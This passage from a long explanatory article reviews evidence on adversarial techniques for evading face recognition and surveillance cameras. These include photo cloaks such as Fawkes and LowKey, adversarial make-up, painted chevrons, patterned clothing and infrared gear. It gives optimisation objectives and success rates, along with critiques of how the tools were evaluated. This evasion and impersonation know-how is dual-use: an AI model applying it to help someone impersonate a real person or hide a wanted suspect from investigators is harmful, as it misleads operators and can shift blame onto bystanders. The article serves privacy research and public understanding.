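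MemGuard also lost its advantage to later attacks. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) tested attacks that ignore the model's scores and use only the category that it predicts. MemGuard had almost no effect on them because it hides only information in the scores. A company that uses MemGuard can at least install a better defence before it answers the next query.

### CAPTCHAs that attack the bot

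Websites can use adversarial CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles perturbed so that bots misread them. The website is then the evader, and the bot's owner is the operator of the model being evaded. Few people would call the website an attacker, although it alters an input to make a model err, as a spammer does to get past a filter.

The puzzle works against any model used to read it. It can keep out scrapers that collect artists' pictures for training, but it would also stop an auditor's script or software that describes images to a blind user.

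Unlike the teacher, a website can replace its puzzles every day and watch how many visitors pass. But there isn't yet strong evidence that the puzzles protect the site. Of the 16 designs in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, researchers had tested five against solvers or processing adapted to the puzzle, and none of the 16 had a record of sustained use. The solvers have also changed since the early designs, which aimed to defeat programs that transcribe distorted letters. The newest designs face commercial models that can interpret a whole picture and agents that can operate a web page.

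### Differences that could help to tell uses apart

The purpose of a perturbation cannot be inferred from its size, the algorithm that produced it, or how well it is hidden. The number of queries isn't much more informative. A fraudster may make a burst of attempts, but an honest auditor may send thousands, and the impersonations on Face++ needed so few that a limit on queries would not always have stopped them.

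A more useful question is whose data the evader alters. An illustrator who cloaks her own drawing is in a different position from someone who tampers with a hospital's scans. But spammers write their own messages too, so owning the data isn't enough to make evasion legitimate. Altering one's own data can also affect other people. If AttriGuard adds ratings for apps the user has never tried, it helps hide her home city but slightly misleads everyone who reads the ratings.

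Dodging and impersonation are easier to separate, because impersonation needs a victim or at least a borrowed identity, and someone who only wants privacy has little need for either. But some face cloaks, including Fawkes, move a face's vector towards a decoy identity, which is technically close to impersonation. A recogniser that always returns its best guess will also give a dodger somebody else's name. Sharif and colleagues therefore suggest that someone seeking privacy may prefer to avoid face detection altogether, so that nobody else is blamed.

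The distinction is useful to operators because raising the threshold for a match makes impersonation harder but dodging easier, since the system also rejects more true matches. When Sharif and colleagues required a probability of 0.85, the man's success rate at impersonating Milla Jovovich fell from 88% to 48%. A bank can therefore raise its threshold to stop impostors, at some inconvenience to honest customers, without making it harder for people to hide from street cameras. Police can't adjust a watchlist's threshold to make dodging harder for a wanted man without also making it harder for a protester, because both are trying to avoid a match.

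## Whether altered photographs hide people from face recognition

Someone who cloaks her photographs wants to post them without helping anyone identify her in a new picture. She controls the photographs she posts but not the new picture, which may come from a street camera or a stranger's phone. The first cloaking tools were reported to work nearly perfectly, but most of those results did not hold up when other researchers tested the tools on different face recognition systems and under more realistic conditions.

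### How Fawkes teaches a model the wrong face

In 2020 a group at the University of Chicago released Fawkes, which alters a person's photographs to poison models trained on them. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) assumes that a company collects a woman's labelled photographs and trains a model to recognise her. The alterations are meant to make the model learn the wrong features, so that it later fails to recognise her in unaltered pictures.

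The program runs on her own computer and uses a surrogate network Φ, which turns a face into a vector. It first chooses a decoy. From a public collection of faces it takes some people at random, averages each person's vectors, and picks the person whose average is farthest from her photographs. For each of her photographs x, it then takes a picture t of the decoy and looks for the perturbation r that solves

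minimise ‖Φ(x + r) − Φ(t)‖, with D(x, x + r) ≤ 0.007

D measures how different two pictures look to people and is zero if they are identical. The cloaked photograph still looks like the person in it, but its vector is close to the decoy's. Each photograph gets its own cloak, which makes the cloaks harder to detect and remove.

Suppose the company trains on the cloaked photographs, and a street camera then takes an unaltered picture of her. The new picture's vector is at distance 3 from those of her cloaked photographs and distance 2 from those of a stranger, Beth, so the model identifies her as Beth. The company's database doesn't have to include the decoy, but it must include someone like Beth, whose photographs are closer to the new picture than the cloaked ones are. In one experiment, the cloaks worked 68% of the time when the model could identify only two people and over 99% of the time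 when it could identify more than six.

When the user and the company used the same network, the cloaks always worked. When the networks differed, the cloaks moved the vectors much less. Shan and colleagues solved this by adversarially training the user's network, and at least 95% of attempts to recognise the user then failed. They also gave three commercial services 50 cloaked photographs of one of the researchers and tested the services on 32 unaltered ones. Cloaks from the adversarially trained network prevented recognition every time at all three services. Ordinary cloaks prevented it every time at Microsoft, 34% of the time at Amazon and never at the Chinese service Face++.

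However, the commercial test involved only one person. The researchers built all four laboratory networks from two collections of faces and two designs, so the surrogate probably resembled its target more than it would resemble an unknown company's system.

The tool spread quickly anyway. *UChicago Researchers Made a Photo-Editing Tool That Hides Your Identity* (Tepper, 2020) reported more than 100,000 downloads within weeks of the tool's release. The University of Chicago put the number at half a million in 2021, and it had passed 840,000 by May 2022. Nobody knows how many of these people kept cloaking their pictures.

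### How LowKey spoils the match

Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, objected that large recognisers don't usually train on each person they identify. They search a gallery for the nearest stored vectors, all computed by one fixed network. LowKey tries to make the gallery photographs useless as references. It has no decoy and simply moves each photograph's vector as far as possible from where it was:

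maximise over x′ the average over i of ½(‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(x′))‖² + ‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(G(x′)))‖²), minus α · LPIPS(x, x′)

Here x′ is the cloaked photograph, and f₁ to f₄ are four surrogate networks. LPIPS is another measure of how different two pictures look, and α sets its weight. G blurs the picture slightly, because an operator might blur it to remove the cloak. A finds the face, straightens it, and crops and resizes the picture, as a real recogniser does before it computes a vector. Most later designers left this step out of their tests, with serious consequences.

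Cherepanova and colleagues gave cloaks to 100 of the 530 celebrities in a standard collection. For the Amazon test they also put a million pictures of other people in the gallery. The services recognised the following shares of new pictures:

| Gallery photographs | Amazon, best match | Amazon, 50 best matches | Microsoft, best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Cloaked with Fawkes | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
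| Cloaked with LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

The column for 50 matches is important because a detective can look through 50 candidates. By that measure, Fawkes made almost no difference.

This is hard to reconcile with Fawkes's perfect score at Amazon a year earlier, especially as Cherepanova and colleagues used the Fawkes team's own code at its strongest setting. The difference may be partly because Shan and colleagues used Amazon's verification service, which decides whether two pictures show the same person. A cloak can push the similarity between two pictures of a person below the threshold for a match, but still leave the cloaked picture more similar to her other one than anyone else's picture is. A search would then find her even though verification fails. Cherepanova and colleagues were also promoting a competing tool, but later tests supported their low opinion of Fawkes.

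### Trainers who adapt and trainers who wait

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested both tools against an operator who can change the recogniser after collecting the pictures. They used more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each test they cloaked every photograph of one celebrity that the operator would collect, and they averaged the results over 20 celebrities. The tools worked fairly well against an ordinary recogniser, which misidentified 55% to 77% of new pictures of cloak users, compared with 8% for everybody else.

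They then acted as a trainer who knows about the tools. They ran each tool on pictures of half the celebrities and trained the recogniser to identify each person from both the cloaked and the unaltered versions. Afterwards, the recogniser made no more errors on cloak users than on the average person. This is easier than ordinary adversarial training because the recogniser has to withstand only one fixed method, not whatever an attacker might try next.

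Another model learned to detect cloaked pictures. It found 99.8% of them, and 99.8% of the pictures it flagged were cloaked. A company that has other pictures of the same person could use such a detector to discard the cloaked ones. The police could use one to single out people who have tried to hide.

A tool that gave every user secret random settings might prevent this kind of adaptation, though designing one was still an open problem. It wouldn't help against a trainer who has never heard of cloaks but installs a better recogniser when one comes out. The original Fawkes substantially raised the error rate of only its own surrogate network. Version 1.0, from April 2021, always fooled its new surrogate and also worked on several older networks. It failed against MagFace, a recogniser published that March, and against one the researchers built from CLIP, OpenAI's general-purpose image model.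 LowKey fooled MagFace but not the CLIP-based recogniser.

People who had used the first version of Fawkes couldn't protect themselves by switching to the second. When half of someone's photographs had the old cloak and half had the new one, the network that the new cloak was designed to fool had an error rate of only 6%.

A company that upgrades its face recogniser for its other customers may defeat cloaks without intending to, even if it wouldn't bother to defeat a few thousand of them deliberately. Defeating cloaks need not reduce accuracy either. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran MagFace first and used a more robust network only when MagFace was unsure, which happened for fewer than 2% of unaltered pictures. The combination was at least as accurate as MagFace alone.

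The experiments on faces show that cloaks can fail on unfamiliar networks, but they don't really show that cloaks weaken with age. MagFace was a month older than the version of Fawkes that failed against it, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. To test the effect of time, the researchers used pictures of ordinary objects. Perturbations computed on leading networks of 2015 worked on other networks of that period but hardly at all on later ones. The practical conclusion is much the same either way, since someone who can't withdraw her pictures needs every later recogniser to fail.

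She also needs every labelled picture of herself to be cloaked. In the example with Beth, if a friend posts one unaltered photograph at distance 1 from the street camera's picture, that photograph becomes the nearest and the recogniser names her correctly. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a single uncloaked picture was enough to defeat the existing tools. Shan and colleagues had reported over 80% success with half the pictures uncloaked, but only by adding an invented extra identity to the data. A trainer can get around this defence too by using only pictures posted before the first cloaking tools came out, so even a perfect cloak would have come too late for most people.

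The study used tidy collections of celebrity pictures and only one cloak user at a time, which may have made the trainer's work easier. But it counted only the recogniser's top match, which favours the person hiding.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concluded that people need legislation to restrict face recognition. They also warned that the tools could reduce some people's privacy, because people who trusted them might post photographs they would otherwise have kept to themselves. That is plausible, but we can't tell from download figures how often it happened.

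The creators of Fawkes had been more hopeful. In 2020 Ben Zhao, a professor on the project, told the University of Chicago's computer science department that he expected some short-term countermeasures but thought such tools would have a significant role in the long run. In 2021 Emily Wenger, a lead developer, discussed the "cat-and-mouse arms race" with Microsoft's recogniser in an interview that the university summarised. Neither statement covers photographs that a company has already copied.

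Shan and colleagues warned that a company with many uncloaked pictures could undo Fawkes's protection. The University of Chicago's *A new tool to protect yourself against facial recognition software* added that Fawkes had no effect on models built from legitimately obtained pictures, such as those used by the police. But Shan and colleagues also claimed that Fawkes gave at least 95% protection however a company trained its model, which the adaptive trainer disproves.

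### What the recogniser actually receives

Since then, designers of cloaks have reported success rates above 90% on recognisers they hadn't used as surrogates. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, accept the measurements but question what they mean. They examined how the designers of thirteen methods from 2021 to 2026 had tested their cloaks, using the released code where possible. Most had shrunk the whole photograph to the recogniser's input size, or cropped it to the box drawn by a face detector.

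A deployed recogniser also aligns the picture before cropping it, by locating five landmarks on the face and then rotating and scaling the picture until they are in standard positions. Of the methods whose tests Parlayıcı and colleagues could read, only one, from 2021, was tested with alignment.

One experiment tested four recognisers on the same 1,000 cloaked photographs, both whole and aligned. A standard cloak, made by repeating small steps of the fast gradient sign method, prevented recognition 54.8% of the time with whole photographs but only 24.4% with aligned ones, a relative loss of 56%. A stronger cloak that concentrates more of the allowed alteration on the face fell from 92.9% to 86.0%, a relative loss of 7%.

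Most of the loss came from resizing the photograph. Cropping its edges weakened the stronger cloak by only 0.4 percentage points. Resizing can undo a cloak that makes the pixels in a row alternately lighter and darker. Software that halves the picture by keeping every second pixel may keep only the lighter ones, and the cloak works as designed. If the crop begins one pixel later, the software keeps only the darker ones and reverses the effect. The standard cloak depends on this kind of fine pattern, and it lost as much as 55.5 percentage points when the software's sampling points moved by half a pixel of the shrunken image. The stronger cloak uses smoother patterns and lost at most 3.5 points. A change of scale weakened it more, because the face is 1.28 times as large in the aligned picture as in the shrunken photograph.

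Success rates can hide how much alignment weakens a cloak, because a cloak that almost always works can lose much of its margin before it starts to fail. Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore also measured the change in cosine similarity between the cloaked photograph and the original. For the standard cloak, alignment raised the similarity by 0.109 on average. If a recogniser declares a match at 0.40, a cloaked photograph with a similarity of 0.35 evades recognition when the recogniser receives it whole. With the average increase from alignment, its similarity would be 0.459, and the recogniser would find a match.

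The stronger cloak's average rise was only 0.013, which gives 0.363, still too low for a match. But one of the four recognisers behaved differently from the others, and without it the average rise was 0.063, which gives 0.413, enough for a match. On three newer recognisers, the average rise was 0.239 for the standard cloak, which gives 0.589, and 0.142 for the stronger one, which gives 0.492, so both photographs would match.

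Because the cause is a mismatch, designers can correct it by including alignment when they compute the cloak, as LowKey did in 2021. The table gives the share of photographs that dodged recognition:

| Cloak | Older recognisers, whole | Older recognisers, aligned | Newer recognisers, whole | Newer recognisers, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.8% | 24.4% | 40.9% | 1.9% |
| Standard, computed through alignment | 68.2% | 74.6% | 56.8% | 47.3% |
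| Stronger | 92.9% | 86.0% | 75.5% | 35.1% |
| Stronger, computed through alignment | 95.9% | 98.2% | 93.0% | 83.9% |

The correction recovered between 24 and 58 percentage points across the newer recognisers and a commercial one, which is good evidence that cloaking can still work against an aligned picture. Every cloak in the table did worse on the newer recognisers than on the older ones, which date from 2016 to 2019. This supports the prediction of Radiya-Dixit and colleagues with evidence from pictures of faces.

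The 56% loss fell to 36% when the researchers computed the standard cloak with each surrogate's own way of preparing pictures, and it varied with the size of the perturbation. The researchers also designed the stronger cloak themselves, so its lead needs independent confirmation. Nobody had trained these recognisers to resist the cloaks, so even 83.9% is a result against an operator who does nothing in response.

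### Thresholds copied from one paper to the next

Ten of the thirteen methods used the same four match thresholds, one for each of the older recognisers, which researchers had copied from paper to paper since 2021. The thresholds are supposed to give a false-accept rate of 1%, and with aligned pictures they roughly do. With whole photographs, they wrongly matched between 2.3% and 5.4% of pairs of different people. Whole photographs of two strangers may share a background and framing, which makes their vectors more similar, so the threshold has to be higher.

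For one recogniser, MobileFace, the copied threshold was 0.302, but the correct one for whole photographs was 0.402. Using the copied threshold makes dodging look harder and impersonation look easier than they are. Suppose a cloaked photograph has a similarity of 0.35 to its original. Under the copied threshold it counts as a match, so dodging appears to have failed, but under the correct threshold it has succeeded. If 0.35 is instead the similarity to somebody whom the cloak is meant to impersonate, the copied threshold wrongly counts the impersonation as a success.

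Many designers report their main results for impersonation. Parlayıcı and colleagues tested two published cloaks that disguise the perturbation as make-up. Correcting the copied thresholds cut the cloaks' success at impersonation from 30.2% to 14.1% and from 31.6% to 14.7%. The researchers could not reproduce the second method's published result of 75.79%, so it would be wrong to subtract their correction from that figure. They found that aligning the photographs caused no clear loss in impersonation, although using whole photographs does exaggerate success at dodging.

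For dodging, the two errors partly cancel. A threshold that is too low makes a cloak look less successful on whole photographs, so the success it loses through alignment also looks smaller. When the researchers corrected the thresholds, the loss they measured roughly doubled.

### Cloaks from 2026

Several of the newest methods are designed to make cloaking more convenient. FaceCloak, presented in *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026), needs only one photograph of the user. It generates a few synthetic pictures of the person with different expressions, poses and lighting; eight are enough. It then computes one perturbation that moves all of them away from the most similar face in a gallery and towards the least similar. The user can add this perturbation to any later photograph almost instantly, whereas Fawkes has to compute a new cloak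 for each one.

On six laboratory recognisers, FaceCloak kept the correct person from being the first result in 85% to 88% of searches on average, depending on the surrogate model, and out of the first five results in 79% to 83%. At these rates, if someone posts 50 altered photographs, about eight to ten would still put their name among the first five results.

If a user applies the same perturbation to all her photographs, anyone who has both the original and the cloaked version of one photograph can subtract one version from the other, recover something close to the perturbation, and remove it from her other pictures. Computing the perturbation also takes more power than most home computers have, so she may need to send her photograph to somebody else's server.

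Protego, another method from 2026, is designed to keep working when the person's pose changes. According to Parlayıcı and colleagues, its designers tested it without a match threshold, so the error in the copied thresholds doesn't affect its results. But the designers cropped the photographs to the face detector's box without aligning them, so the results may not carry over to a deployed recogniser.

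*Flux-Guard* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines cloaking with photo editing. The user describes a change in words, a generative model edits the portrait, and the system adjusts the result so that recognisers match it to another, chosen person. This suits people who already edit their portraits before posting them. Wang and colleagues report that it also works on commercial services. However, the method protects the user by impersonating someone else, and if that person is real, a search could lead a stalker or the police to that person.

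Almost all these methods require the user to process each picture before uploading it. CamPro, from 2024, applies the protection inside the camera, so the owner couldn't forget to cloak a picture, but it wouldn't affect photographs that friends take with their own phones. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues found little evidence that protective perturbations of any kind work outside controlled benchmarks, and this is still mostly true of the newer face cloaks.

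### Commercial services and face search engines

Researchers have mostly relied on paid services such as Amazon Rekognition and Face++ for realistic tests. Parlayıcı and colleagues compared these with laboratory tests. The standard cloak appeared to succeed 72.0% of the time with whole photographs in the laboratory, but only 13.1% of the time on Face++. Their laboratory test with aligned pictures had given a similar rate, 13.0%. In two tests on Amazon's service, success rates also fell, from 100% and 72% in the laboratory to 18% and 8%.

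Including face alignment when computing the cloaks raised their success on Face++ by 27.3 points for one cloak and 43.4 for the other. LowKey's strong results against Amazon's and Microsoft's services in 2021 fit this pattern, since it already included alignment. But those results apply to the services as of 2021, and both companies can replace their recognisers without telling people who rely on cloaks.

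These services compare pictures that the customer supplies. PimEyes and Clearview AI search large collections that they have gathered from the internet, and none of these experiments tested either one. Their recognisers may differ from Amazon's, and their collections may contain uncloaked pictures that the person has forgotten or never seen. For example, an uncloaked photograph on an old employer's website can let PimEyes identify someone even if their cloak passed every test on Face++.

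### What a user can rely on today

A teacher who has had public photographs online for ten years gains very little by cloaking a new one, because a search engine can match a stranger's picture of her to any of the old ones. If she cloaked some of those with Fawkes in 2020, she should treat them as uncloaked too. BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* recommends Fawkes as working protection, but in March 2025 the software index Ecosyste.ms showed that its developers had last changed the code in August 2023.

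Somebody with no labelled pictures online is in a better position. If she opens a public profile and uses a recent cloak that accounts for alignment, a recogniser not adapted to that cloak may well fail to match her. She can't check whether it has failed, though, or expect the protection to last. It might be enough for an account she needs for a few months, but relying on it would be reckless for a woman hiding from a violent former partner, because he needs only one successful search and can try again next year with a better engine.

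Cloaking her own posts doesn't alter a passport or custody photograph that the police already hold.

When deciding whether to post a photograph, it is safest to assume that the cloak will fail. A person can reduce what a company collects, whichever recogniser it uses, by limiting who can see her albums, deleting old public pictures and asking friends not to tag her in theirs. Shan and colleagues themselves recommended removing such tags and using privacy laws to get pictures taken down. These steps don't remove copies that a company has already made, but they still work when a better recogniser comes out.

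## Whether clothing and make-up defeat surveillance cameras

Someone walking past a street camera can change how she looks but not the picture it takes, and she has to do so before she knows where the camera is or what software will process the picture. Designers have tried patterned clothes, face paint, natural-looking make-up and infrared lamps. Several of these have fooled particular programs, but they usually work much less well on real people than in digital tests.

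### From a pattern on a screen to a pattern on a person

A perturbation in a digital photograph reaches the software more or less as it was designed. Printing or painting, street lighting and the camera lens can all alter a physical pattern before it reaches the software. Ink can't reproduce every colour a screen shows, and the pattern looks different to the camera when fabric folds or the wearer turns their head.

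Distance alone can make a pattern disappear from a camera's image. Suppose a face 15 centimetres wide is 200 pixels across when the person is close to the camera. Each pixel covers 0.75 millimetres, so dark and light stripes five millimetres wide are each nearly seven pixels across. At ten times the distance, the face is 20 pixels across, each pixel covers 7.5 millimetres, and the stripes blend into one colour.

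Designers deal with this by optimising over many simulated conditions. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, describe a method called Expectation Over Transformations as the standard one. Let T be a random change, such as a rotation or dimmer light, and c the wearer. The designer looks for the pattern r that solves

maximise over r the average over T of L(f(T(x + r)), c)

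where L is again the recogniser's loss for the wearer. For example, a recogniser might declare a match at a similarity of 0.4, and the designer might simulate four conditions. One pattern lowers the similarity to 0.1 in bright light from the front but leaves it at 0.6 in the other three conditions. Another gives 0.35 in all four. The first looks more impressive in a demonstration, but its average is 0.475, so a designer who minimises the average picks the second, which evades recognition every time. The method can't prepare a pattern for conditions that nobody simulated, and Borsukiewicz and colleagues add that flat stickers made this way fit badly on a face, which curves and moves.

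### Three tasks that press reports confuse

Person detection finds a human body in a picture, face detection finds a face, and face recognition compares that face with stored ones. Reports about clothes that make people "invisible" often treat these as one task, although a pattern that defeats one may not affect the others.

A patterned jumper that makes a person detector mistake a woman for a giraffe may not hide her from face recognition. If the operator's face software searches the whole picture, it will still find her uncovered face and can match it with her passport photograph. The jumper hides her from that software only if the system looks for faces solely where it has already detected a person. Make-up, as The Indian Express explains, may prevent a match without stopping the software from detecting a face, and a person detector can still follow the wearer from one camera to the next.

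Fabric printed with false faces adds decoys for face recognition software to process. If the software detects 20 faces on a shirt and the wearer's own face above them, it can compare all 21, and the real one can still match. The decoys use the operator's computing time and may cause false alerts, but they hide the wearer only if the system stops before it reaches the real face.

### Natural make-up in a corridor

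In the best-known success, Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel looked for make-up that a security guard wouldn't notice (*Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*, 2021). They computed which parts of each participant's face contributed most to identifying the person and used a selfie app to add make-up there in a photograph. A make-up artist then copied the result onto the participant's face.

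The 20 participants, aged 20 to 28, were on the system's list of wanted people. They walked along a corridor past two cameras, in varying light and at different angles. The recogniser identified them in 47.57% of the frames when they wore no make-up, 33.73% with random make-up, and 1.22% with the computed make-up.

The university advertised a success rate "as high as 98 percent" on some systems, but the recogniser also missed people without any make-up in more than half the frames. The design still clearly mattered, since random make-up reduced the share of recognised frames by 29% and the computed make-up by 97%.

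Whether the make-up protects a passer-by depends on the operator's rule for raising an alert. If the camera takes 100 frames of each walk, it recognises a bare-faced person in about 48 of them and a person wearing the computed make-up in about one. An operator who waits for five matching frames will miss the person wearing make-up, but one who acts on a single frame may not.

The study tested only one target recogniser, and its participants were all young adults. It also provides little evidence that improvised make-up works. In October 2026 the actor Richa Chadha advised protesters in India to draw extra eyes and lips on their faces and to cover their eyebrows. The Indian Express pointed out that the Ben-Gurion researchers had used machine learning to design make-up against specific models, and hadn't shown that unusual make-up works in general.

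### Stripes and chevrons

Borsukiewicz and colleagues, at the University of Luxembourg, wanted a pattern that anyone could paint and that would work on any face. They limited themselves to stripes and chevrons, which a program can describe by width, angle and colours. The program blends a pattern P with a photograph x:

x′ = (1 − t)x + tP, with t = 0.4

Skin with brightness 200 under a dark stripe of brightness 50 becomes 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 50 = 140. The program then adjusts the pattern to lower the similarity between pictures of the same person. Small errors in colour, width or angle usually changed a recogniser's accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the painter doesn't have to be exact.

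The researchers first had GPT-5.2 draw the patterns realistically on photographs of 32 people. The most effective chevron pattern cut the average accuracy of ten face recognisers to 26.2%. The researchers then painted the faces of 20 volunteers of varied ethnic backgrounds and took 1,120 photographs in five poses and at two distances. In these photographs, average accuracy was 99.5% without paint, 94.9% with a random pattern and 80.2% with the same chevrons.

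The paper describes the patterns as highly effective against convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small neighbouring patches, and as having mixed results against vision transformers, a newer design that relates distant parts of a picture to each other. The results on real faces divide less clearly by type of network. The three transformers recognised the people with chevrons 91% to 94% of the time, but the most accurate recogniser, at 97.2%, was a convolutional network. Two versions of FaceNet, an older convolutional network, did worst, at 48.7% and 55.3%. A protester who knows only that a camera uses a convolutional network can therefore infer very little about whether chevrons will defeat it.

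Part of the gap between 26.2% and 80.2% may come from the photographs rather than the paint. The volunteers' pictures were sharp and evenly lit, and the researchers took all of each person's pictures on the same day, so two pictures of one person were very similar to begin with. The chevrons noticeably reduced the similarity, but often not enough to bring it below the threshold for a match. Pictures from a distant street camera would start out less similar, so the same reduction would be more likely to prevent a match.

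Several volunteers also found that Face ID wouldn't unlock their phones. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suspect that phones use an especially strict threshold for a match. This is plausible, because an owner the phone rejects can type a code instead. Police searching for a suspect have more reason to accept near matches, which an officer can then review.

### The same disguises a year later

In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) started with 120 ideas from professional designers for hiding a face, and ignored how the software works. They tried 50 of the ideas on themselves, and 19 fooled the software. Most of the make-up failed, as did masks that left the eyes and the bridge of the nose visible.

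They turned the successful ideas into seven disguises, including snoods (tubes of thin patterned fabric pulled over the face), safety goggles and a hat that shines white light on the wearer. In 2023, 39 people wore each of them while walking towards a camera placed as it would be at an entrance gate. The researchers ran the recordings through 54 configurations of open-source software, and in January 2024 they ran the same recordings through three newer recognisers. The table gives the share of people whom the best configuration identified in each round:

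| Disguise | White (22 people) | Brown (9 people) | Black (8 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, then 100% | 89%, then 100% | 88%, then 100% |
| Snood with lines | 18%, then 76% | 33%, then 100% | 25%, then 62% |
| Snood with blobs | 33%, then 90% | 33%, then 89% | 25%, then 50% |
| Goggles | 40%, then 68% | 44%, then 89% | 43%, then 38% |
| Hat with light on | 55%, then 45% | 78%, then 100% | 75%, then 88% |

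This is unusually direct evidence that disguises become less effective over time, because only the software changed. The best of the newer recognisers was built to handle poor images in general, and that was enough to make old footage a risk to people whom earlier software had missed. None of the newer recognisers had been trained to recognise people wearing snoods.

The figures overstate the software's performance in one respect, because they use the best configuration for each disguise, whereas an operator has to choose one for all of them. The camera's position also mattered a great deal. In an earlier trial with 14 people, two recognisers identified every bare-faced person at the gate. With a camera high in the corner of a hall, the better of the two scored above 70% only when people had bare faces or wore the lighted hat with its lights off.

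Disguises can also shift suspicion onto someone who isn't hiding. When white participants walked past bare-faced, the software mistook them for one bearded Indian man 55 times. When they wore the disguises, it did so about 950 times, but each person made ten disguised walks for every bare-faced one. For the same number of walks, mistakes rose from 55 to about 95.

### The noRecognition project

At the Def Con hacker conference in Las Vegas on 7 August 2026, a Toyota Yaris covered in a geometric pattern passed a Flock camera, which many American towns use to read number plates. The security specialist Bill Swearingen had designed the pattern in a project called noRecognition. According to the project, the camera recorded the car but raised no alert. Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock* reports that nobody has published the camera's alert log, so outsiders can't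 check this claim.

Swearingen's program generates a pattern, tests it on a detector and changes it whenever the detector still finds the person or vehicle. A detector gives each possible object a confidence score and discards those that score below a cut-off. In an example on the project's website, a man scores 0.89 in an ordinary T-shirt but below the cut-off of 0.25 in one printed with a pattern.

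The project claims 31.7 million digital trials on eleven targets, in which the program simulated the printing and filming and had white-box access to the detectors. The best result on a detector taken from a real camera was 148 misses out of 240, or 61.7%. This rate may not hold in the street, because Borsukiewicz and colleagues' chevrons did much worse on skin than on a screen.

According to TechSpot, Swearingen says his program has produced patterns that defeat all eleven detectors. Assodigitale notes that no single pattern has been shown to do so. Both can be true if different patterns defeat different detectors, but a wearer can't change shirts for each camera. The published scores are for detection, although Swearingen's talk at another conference that month was about whether clothing could fool face recognition. The show notes to Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing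 Fool Facial Recognition?*, an interview with him, treat detection and face recognition as different problems.

By the end of August the project had raised more than $130,000 to make clothes. Fast Company Middle East reports that the project will make 50 of each item, each with a pattern generated for one person, and that it keeps its strongest patterns off the internet so that operators can't train on them. This secrecy is sensible, because trainers defeated photo cloaks by adapting to them. But it also prevents independent testers from checking the strongest patterns, and anyone who watches the recordings can easily follow a person wearing a shirt that nobody else owns.

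### Clothes on sale and infrared light

The designer Nicole Scheller founded the label Urban Privacy in Leipzig in 2017, according to *Can fashion beat facial recognition?* (Yaacov, 2026). The label prints false faces on its clothes, and Digital Trends lists its T-shirts from €35 and its hoodies from €65. Cap_able, an Italian brand, charges €620 for a knitted hoodie and says that versions of YOLO, a widely used object detector, have classified its designs as animals. This claim concerns person detection, and the hoodie leaves the wearer's face uncovered.

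The researcher Jennifer Bell told The Guardian that these products haven't had independent real-world testing. In a simple test of this kind, the same people could walk past several cameras in plain and patterned clothes, with someone other than the manufacturer choosing the cameras and counting the matches.

Infrared methods act on the camera's sensor instead of the model. Night-vision cameras pick up infrared light, which people can't see, and Urban Privacy's experimental coat has infrared lamps around the hood to dazzle these cameras. A software update won't defeat such a coat, but the coat may not affect an ordinary daylight camera. Petrelli and colleagues made infrared glasses that failed in daylight with one of their cameras. The news site 404 Media tested lenses that reflect infrared and found that they blocked Face ID. *Anti-Surveillance Tech Is Coming as the Demand for Anti-AI Detection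 Increases* points out that an ordinary daylight photograph still identifies the wearer.

### Who takes part in the tests

In *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020), Albert, Delano and colleagues criticised papers that described attacks as "real world" after minimal physical testing, often done as an afterthought, and that gave few details about the people involved. They considered this an ethical and safety problem as well as a scientific one, since people may rely on the results.

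Later tests have included more people than the three who wore Sharif and colleagues' spectacles, but they are still small. A pattern that fails on one person in seven has about a 5% chance, (6/7)²⁰, of working on all 20 randomly chosen volunteers. A perfect result with 20 people therefore rules out only failure rates higher than about one in seven. If the volunteers are all young or all white, the result is even weaker evidence about everyone else.

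In 2023 the lighted hat hid ten of the 22 white participants from the best configuration, but only two of the eight black participants, compared with one when their faces were bare. Petrelli and colleagues suggest that bright light washes out the features of a pale face and makes those of a dark face clearer. Their first trial included only white people, so if they had stopped there, they could have recommended the hat to people it hardly protects. Some face recognition systems misidentify black and Asian people more often than white people, so they have an additional reason to want protection that works.

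The most realistic test would use a commercial recogniser, but this raises an ethical problem because the researchers might lose control of the images of volunteers' faces. Petrelli and colleagues therefore used only open-source software on their own computers, although they knew that commercial systems perform better. Borsukiewicz and colleagues followed their ethics panel's decision to keep their pictures of painted faces private. This protects the volunteers but makes the results harder to check.

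### Patterns that people notice

A woman with chevrons painted on her face may confuse a face recognition system, but police officers on the street will notice her. An officer can describe her over the radio, follow her or photograph her after she has washed the paint off. The paint makes her easier to find if she is the only painted person among 5,000 marchers, but it no longer singles her out if half of them wear the same pattern. This drawback is therefore greatest for the first few people to try it.

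Some researchers have tried to make patterns less conspicuous. The Ben-Gurion make-up looks ordinary, and Long, Jiang and colleagues made a T-shirt that looks plain black until a heating element brings out the pattern (*Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, 2026). The wearer can choose when to show the pattern, but it is still conspicuous whenever it is in use.

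The designers reply that people are supposed to notice their designs. Cap_able's founder, Rachele Didero, says that people can refuse cookies on a website but have no such choice in the street. In The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend*, Scheller says that eye-catching clothes can protect identity and raise awareness at the same time. A design can raise awareness even if it doesn't fool the software. Adam Harvey warns that the looks he designed for CV Dazzle in 2010 no longer do, but people still cite them in arguments about surveillance.

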